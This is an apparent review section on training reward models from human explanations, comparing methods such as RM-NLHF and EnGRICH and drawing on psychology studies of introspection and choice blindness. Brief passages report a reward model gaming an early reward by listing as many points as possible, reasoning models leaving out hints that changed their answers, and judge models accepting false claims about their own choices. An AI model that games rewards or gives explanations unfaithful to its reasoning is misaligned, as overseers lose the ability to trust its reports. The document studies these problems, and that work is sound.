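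In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when Gemini-2.5-Pro picked the labelled winner of a pair, 26% of its critiques were flawed. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters. Correct picks with flawed critiques were very rare on mathematical problems, where faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right number.

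In one example, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model wrote that both were factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The human labeller also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors.

A critique counts as flawed here if it has too little in common with the human one, so a model that finds a different but valid reason also counts as wrong. The true rates may be lower. Wang, Wang and colleagues checked the measure against 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand:

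| Model that checks the critique | Correct without the human critique | Correct when comparing main points with the human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 24 of 49 | 42 of 49 |

The sample is small, but the human critiques evidently contained information that these models couldn't work out reliably for themselves.

Their method, RM-NLHF, turns this comparison into a training signal. A language model extracts the main points from the human critique and the reward model's critique and counts the matches. The score, known as F1, is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of points in both critiques. The reward is then:

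- 0 if the reward model picks the wrong winner,
- 1 if it picks the right winner but the score is 0.5 or less,
- 1 + λ if it picks the right winner and the score is above 0.5, where λ is the size of the bonus.

Suppose the labeller gave one main reason. A critique that gives this reason and one other scores 2/3 and earns the bonus, but a critique that gives it and two others scores 0.5 and doesn't. This discourages long lists. In an early version, the score depended only on how many of the labeller's points the critique covered, and the reward model learned to produce as many points as possible.

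Most preference datasets contain no human critiques, so Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the bonus for pairs that have only a label. In their main experiment, 36,255 of about 164,000 pairs had critiques. The 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 63.4% accuracy on seven benchmarks with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven scores it lists.) Both versions used the same pairs and labels, so the critiques improved accuracy by about 1.9 points without reducing the number of comparisons.

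They also tested how many critiques the method needs. On HelpSteer3, they hid the critiques for half of the pairs and used the predicted bonus for those pairs instead. This worked about as well as using all the critiques, as long as the predictor kept training alongside the reward model. Giving those pairs no bonus worked worse than using labels alone for every pair, perhaps because critiques of the same quality then earned different rewards on different pairs. The predictor therefore halved the number of critiques needed, while the number of comparisons stayed the same.

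### Getting more from each critique

The bonus in RM-NLHF reduces a whole critique to a yes or a no. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of its content. Their method works as follows:

1. A strong language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human critique into a list of specific points, such as "Response B gets the multiplication wrong".
2. A smaller model learns to write such a list from the prompt and the two responses alone. It can then write lists for pairs without a human critique.
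3. Another model checks the reward model's critique against the list and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect.
4. If the reward model picks the labelled winner, its reward is 1 + q/2, where

$$q=\frac{2\times\text{matched}}{2\times\text{matched}+\text{missing}+2\times\text{incorrect}}$$

5. If all eight attempts at a pair pick the wrong winner, the reward model revises one of them with the marked list as a hint. It doesn't see the label.

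If a critique matches two points, misses one and gets one wrong, q is 4/7 and the reward is about 1.29. If it matches all four, the reward is 1.5. After training, the reward model works without the list or the other models.

The training data consisted of 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 came from HelpSteer3 and had human critiques. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two starting models.

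| Training method | Pairs used | Pairs with critiques used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 12,000 | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, labels only | 60,000 | 0 | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RC-GRPO, which rewards agreement with human reasons | 12,000 | 12,000 | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 12,000 | 66.2% | 67.2% |
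| EnGRICH, with critique rewards and hints only on pairs with human critiques | 60,000 | 12,000 | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 12,000 | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH beat training on labels alone by 3.3 and 2.9 points. RM-NLHF hardly differed from labels alone in this test, so the benefit of its bonus may depend on the model and the data. Training on imitation of the human critiques was worse than training on labels alone for both models, and made Qwen slightly less accurate than before training.

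RC-GRPO comes closest to measuring how many comparisons explanations save. It used only the 12,000 pairs with critiques and was almost as accurate as the label-only method with 60,000 pairs. This could mean that one explained comparison replaces about five plain ones, but Li, Wang and colleagues don't report how accurate the label-only method is with the same 12,000 pairs. Each of these pairs had at least three human labellers and passed a strict filter, so they may be more useful than the average pair even without their critiques.

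Much of EnGRICH's gain came from applying the human criteria to the other 48,000 pairs. When the critique rewards and hints applied only to pairs with human critiques, Gemma did no better than with labels alone, and Qwen's gain fell from 3.3 points to about 1.3. A critique is therefore more useful if the learner can apply its criteria to other pairs.

EnGRICH's critique rewards also reduced the share of correct choices that came with a flawed critique, from 34% to 28% for Qwen and from 26% to 17% for Gemma. Another language model followed every instruction in 87.1% of test prompts after training with EnGRICH's reward model, compared with 83.7% after training with the label-only reward model.

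In another experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues used 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 human critiques. Accuracy improved with more critiques, and even a few thousand helped. But they used all 60,000 labels each time, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels the critiques could replace.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the human critiques from the effect of Qwen3.7-Max's help. Qwen3.7-Max turned the critiques into lists and helped train the model that checks them, so smaller models that got no human critiques also got no help from Qwen3.7-Max. A comparison with lists that Qwen3.7-Max wrote without seeing any human critiques would have shown how much the human reasons added.

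### Principles from a few dozen labels

Language models can also infer general reasons from labels when nobody has written any down. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) summarises a set of labels as a short list of principles. For each labelled pair, a language model proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges similar principles, tests each one on all the pairs and keeps those that predict the labels best. A language model then uses the list to judge new pairs.

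Findeis and colleagues tested this on human labels from AlpacaEval, using 65 pairs to find the principles and another 65 to test them. GPT-4o's choices already matched most of these labels, and giving it the principles didn't improve the match. To create preferences that differed from GPT-4o's, they reversed all the labels. GPT-4o then matched 27% of the test labels without the principles and 66% with them. With 324 training pairs and 324 test pairs, the figures were 34% and 61%.

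Sixty-five labels were therefore enough to change GPT-4o's judgments a great deal. But the learned principles were less useful than knowing that the labels were reversed, since taking the opposite of each of GPT-4o's judgments would have been right 73% of the time. Using five times as many training pairs didn't help, which suggests that relying on a short list of principles limited performance more than the number of labels did.

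A few dozen labels can be enough because the language model supplies plausible rules and the labels are only needed to choose among them. Choosing 3 rules out of 400 takes about 23 bits, and a label from a perfectly consistent person provides up to one bit. This advantage mostly disappears on close pairs. If every pair had a reward gap of 0.2, each label would provide at most 0.007 bits, and even an ideal learner would need more than 3,000 labels to choose the rules.

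Findeis and colleagues also wrote personal lists of three principles for two users of Chatbot Arena, one with 9 labels and one with 12. Each list improved predictions of its own user's choices but worked poorly for the other user. However, they tested the principles on the same labels they used to find them, so the results don't show whether the lists describe the users correctly. With so few labels, a rule can easily fit by chance. Among 100 rules unrelated to a person's taste, about two will match at least eight of nine labels.

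With a larger dataset, a principle's fit to the existing labels is better evidence that it predicts new ones, although several different lists of principles may predict them equally well. The method also doesn't show that people had these principles in mind.

### What happens on close pairs

Just and colleagues argue for adding explanations partly because it is hard to see why one response won when the two are closely matched. But their main results don't separate close pairs from clear ones, and neither do those of RM-NLHF, EnGRICH or *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The "hard" category in RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks for EnGRICH, contains pairs in which the worse response is longer or has more formatting, which doesn't make the two responses close in reward. A direct test would be to train on the HelpSteer3 pairs rated "slightly better", with and without their critiques.

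Results may differ on close pairs because a language model that explains a label after the fact justifies whichever response won. At a gap of 0.2, the worse response wins 45% of the time, and the model then justifies the worse response. Its explanation may mention a real advantage, such as better accuracy, but the model has no information about whether that advantage influenced the labeller or the choice was close to random. A labeller's own explanation could provide that information.

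RM-NLHF and EnGRICH use human explanations, but they give a critique credit only if the reward model also picks the labelled winner. This rule makes sense on clear pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques, and that dropping the rule reduced average accuracy by about 0.6 points.

The same rule can discard a good critique when the choice is a close trade-off. Suppose one response is clearer and the other more accurate. The reward model's critique may identify the same differences the labeller saw, but it receives no reward if the model picks a different winner. This probably had little effect in the experiments, because HelpSteer3 records its remaining disagreements about the winner as ties, which have no winner for a reward model to pick. On a dataset that kept such pairs and their individual labels, the rule could waste much of the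 information in the explanations.

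## When do explanations mislead, and are they worth their cost?

A labeller's stated reason is least reliable when something they didn't notice, such as the order of the responses, decided their choice. This can easily happen on a close pair, where a small influence is enough to change the choice. An explanation can still be worth collecting if giving it takes little time compared with making the choice, as it does when the labeller has to read two long responses first.

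### Reasons for choosing between identical things

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in what looked like a consumer survey. The pairs were identical, which made the comparison as close as possible, yet people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that ratio corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

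Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, doubt that these people gave false reasons. Shoppers tend to look from left to right, and may prefer each new item if it seems no worse than the last. They would then choose the right-most pair while judging only quality, so "quality" would be an honest answer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptics about introspection have misread the study. But an honest reason is no more useful to a learner here. A shopper who said the chosen pair had a finer knit would be wrong, because all the stockings had the same knit.

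Nisbett and Wilson argue that people work out their reasons from general ideas about what causes what, and get them right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the error rates they found aren't typical. A labeller who says they rejected an answer because it recommended ten times the safe dose is probably giving the real reason. But if two answers are nearly equal, something much less noticeable may have decided the choice.

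In another of their experiments, students watched an interview with a lecturer who was either warm or cold. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said that these features had lowered their opinion of him, when in fact their opinion of him had lowered their ratings of the features. Similarly, someone asked about a single feature such as clarity may call the response they already prefer clearer, even if clarity had nothing to do with the preference.

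Newell and Shanks also review evidence that people often do know what they rely on, especially if researchers ask at the right time. When people rated, straight after each prediction, how much they had used each clue, their ratings matched the weights that a statistical analysis estimated from their predictions. Thirteen stockbrokers who gave general weights afterwards did worse, with a correlation of 0.34 between stated and actual weights. In a third study, doctors picked the three policies most like their own from charts of 12 prescribing policies. Their picks included their actual policy 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they had made the decisions ten months earlier.

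### Reasons for choices people didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two faces. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Some who missed the swap gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. Raters found no difference in detail, emotion or certainty between explanations of swapped and real choices, so a developer can't expect to recognise an invented reason by its tone.

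The swaps went unnoticed as often with dissimilar faces as with similar ones. But two faces can look very different and be equally attractive, so this doesn't show whether people notice fewer swaps when the choice is close. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues came closer to testing this by also asking participants how certain they were and how attractive they found each face. The 32 participants noticed 16.9% of 160 swaps at the time. Neither certainty nor the difference in attractiveness predicted which swaps they noticed. After a participant had noticed one swap, certainty did predict whether they noticed later ones, but this result comes from only 30 trials.

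People may also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of people who had chosen between photographs. Pupils widened after swaps whether or not people reported them, and participants often failed to mention swaps they had noticed. The researchers had expected people to catch more swaps when one photograph had a clearly higher beauty rating, and this difference strongly affected the results. This is some evidence that people catch fewer swaps when the choice is close.

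Detection rates vary widely between studies. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people caught 40.5% of 264 altered answers. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents caught about a tenth of swaps at the time, while children choosing between toys caught more than half.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to chatbot responses. Fifty people each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, and for four of those pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants reported only 9% of the 200 swaps. Language models, with some human checking, then classified what each written reason referred to.

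| What the reason referred to | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 21% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

People failed to report 91% of swaps, but their reasons were better than that figure suggests. When they missed a swap and gave a specific reason, the reason still matched the response they had really chosen 62% of the time. These people seem to have remembered something about their choice, although a reason that fits the chosen text may still not be what decided it.

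Nobody swaps the responses in ordinary labelling, so these experiments don't show how often ordinary reasons are false. Vague reasons may be a more common problem. If ordinary labellers were as vague as Wu's participants, a developer would pay for about three explanations for every two with any specific content.

### When giving a reason changes the preference

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. Before rating them, one group wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the other wrote about their choice of university subject. Ratings from the group that wrote about the jams correlated at only 0.11 with experts' rankings, compared with 0.55 for the other group. The jams weren't close in quality by the experts' standards, with ranks of 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel.

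Wilson and Schooler suggest that people focus on reasons they can easily put into words and then base their preferences on those reasons. In a second study, with 243 students choosing courses, rating every attribute of every course also reduced agreement with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler think that considering so many attributes made the courses seem more alike. If the same happened with chatbot responses, a long checklist would narrow the reward gaps and make the labels noisier.

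The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out several weaknesses in the jam study. Students tasted all five jams before writing their reasons, so they may have forgotten or confused the tastes. In an early version, five people wrote their reasons after tasting each jam and agreed more with the experts, though five is too few to prove anything. The students' reasons also matched their own ratings closely.

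If people build a preference out of the reasons they can state, their explanation correctly describes the label, but they might have given a different label if nobody had asked them to explain. Agreement with experts isn't always the goal, since a chatbot's user may like a jam that experts don't. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that thinking about a preference may make it better informed, but argue that the resulting change can do harm.

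Explaining a choice can also strengthen it for a while. After the experiment, Taya and colleagues found that people rated the chosen face 0.68 standard deviations above the rejected one if they had only chosen, and 0.91 above it if they had also explained the choice. The gap was 0.38 if they had explained a swapped choice. About two weeks later, all three gaps were between 0.54 and 0.58. People saw one face again while they wrote their explanations, which may account for part of the effect.

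A developer can reduce this risk by recording the label before asking for the reason. Some risk remains because labellers who know the question is coming may choose whichever response is easier to defend. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) warns more broadly that developers may be mistaking effects of the questioning for human values, and proposes tests to separate the two before training.

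### Reasons written by language models

A language model that explains a person's label can only guess at the person's reason. Its explanation may fit the pair, unlike the shuffled explanations that Just and colleagues tested, but still miss why the person made that choice.

A model may come up with the reason for its choice only after making it. Wu had 15 language models judge 200 pairs and then told them, wrongly, that they had preferred the other response. Nine models almost always objected, and the other six accepted the false claim 4% to 33% of the time. When the models had first given only a choice, without any reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, and three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it. These four models had apparently been checking the claim against their earlier written reasoning, and without it they more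 often justified a choice they hadn't made.

Wu reports that models gave in more often when their first preference was "weak", meaning only that it disagreed with the human label. Models can also disagree with the label on pairs with a wide gap, so the test doesn't measure how the size of the gap affects these explanations.

Reasoning written before an answer can also leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

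An easy way to check an AI judge is to swap the order of the two responses. If the verdict changes, an explanation that discusses only the content omits part of what decided it. Feng, Wang and colleagues found that verdicts change more often on close pairs, so explanations that mention only content are more likely to be incomplete for those pairs, where developers would most like to rely on them.

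### When asking for reasons improves labels

Studies of annotator rationales, the passages a labeller marks as evidence for a label, are more encouraging. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) collected rationales for positive and negative film reviews. For each marked passage, they made a copy of the review without it and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. This made the classifier significantly more accurate. Marking the passages roughly doubled the time per review.

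In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and to copy out a passage that supported their judgment. Across 10,000 judgments, asking for a passage made the judgments more reliable and added almost no time once workers had some experience. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusions in a longer analysis, *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*.

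This seems to conflict with the jam study, but the tasks differ. Someone who has to copy out a passage must look for it, which makes guessing harder, and anyone can check whether it supports the judgment. People judging the taste of jam have no such evidence to cite. When comparing chatbot responses, a labeller can quote a false date but may struggle to say why one joke is funnier. Asking for a quotation should therefore help most with errors of fact or reasoning, and least with matters of taste. The rationale studies used judgments of single documents, so they don't show how well the method works on close pairs.

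### The break-even rule

Suppose a label takes one unit of time and an explanation takes another c units. If a learner needs N plain comparisons or M explained ones to reach the same accuracy, the explained ones take less time when

$$M(1+c) < N, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{N}{M} > 1+c$$

Explanations are therefore worth collecting only if they reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of more than 1 + c. The table applies this threshold to the rationale studies and two illustrations. The first uses the 10.4 minutes that graduate students in Feng, Wang and colleagues' study took per hard pair, and assumes that writing a sentence takes one minute. The times for robot clips are assumed.

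| Task | Explanation time relative to a label, c | Comparisons must fall by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, experienced workers | close to 0 | about 1 |
| Two long responses, 10.4 minutes plus 1 minute | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Film reviews | about 1 | 2 |
| Two robot clips, 10 seconds plus 30 seconds | 3 | 4 |

When responses are long, explanations can save time with a much smaller reduction in the number of comparisons, because reading already takes up most of the labeller's time. With short clips, even halving the number of comparisons doesn't save time. At the times in the last row, the 200 explained comparisons in Holk and colleagues' simulation would take 8,000 seconds, while the 400 plain ones would take 4,000.

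A developer can reduce the required factor by asking for reasons on only some pairs. If a share q of the comparisons comes with an explanation, the factor has to exceed 1 + qc. With reasons on a quarter of the clip comparisons, this threshold falls from 4 to 1.75. That share was almost enough in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, where the reason was always the same.

An explanation also has to be compared with the best use of plain labels. In the example of the red and blue boxes, about three labels on a new pair would settle the question, so one explanation is worth collecting only if it takes less time than those three labels. If we compared it only with more labels on the same pairs, we would choose the explanation under the rule however long it took.

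Explanations written by a language model take none of the labeller's time, so c is close to zero in human effort. They still require computation and do harm when their reasons are wrong, which the rule leaves out. The rule also leaves out any improvement in the labels themselves. If asking for a passage stops people from guessing, the developer may gain from asking even without training on the passages.

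### More labels or more careful ones

A developer could also spend the extra time on more careful labels. On a close pair, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/β², where β is Xing's attention multiplier. If a careful label takes k times as long as a quick one, it pays when

$$\frac{\beta_{\text{careful}}}{\beta_{\text{quick}}} > \sqrt{k}$$

Doubling the time per label is worthwhile if it raises attention by more than 41%, for example from 0.5 to above 0.71. On a close pair, people who guess on half of all questions need about four times as many labels as fully attentive people, so making them fully attentive halves the total time even if each label takes twice as long. Once people are fully attentive, taking longer doesn't help, and the time is better spent on more labels.

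Careful labels may also avoid systematic errors, which collecting more labels can't correct. To see where wrong labels do the most harm, Wu trained small reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the narrowest gaps changed which response the model scored higher in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed pairs had the widest gaps. This is an extreme test, since ordinary noise would reverse fewer than half of the labels on close pairs.

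*Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats it as an open question whether giving labellers more time to reflect helps, since they then produce less data. It notes that people should ideally make both very easy and very hard choices quickly. But a pair can look like a toss-up because labellers have missed something. If most of them overlook a misplaced zero in a drug dose, getting a reliable majority could take hundreds of quick labels, while one labeller who checks the dose will almost certainly be right. The check is then worthwhile even if it takes a hundred times as long as a quick label.
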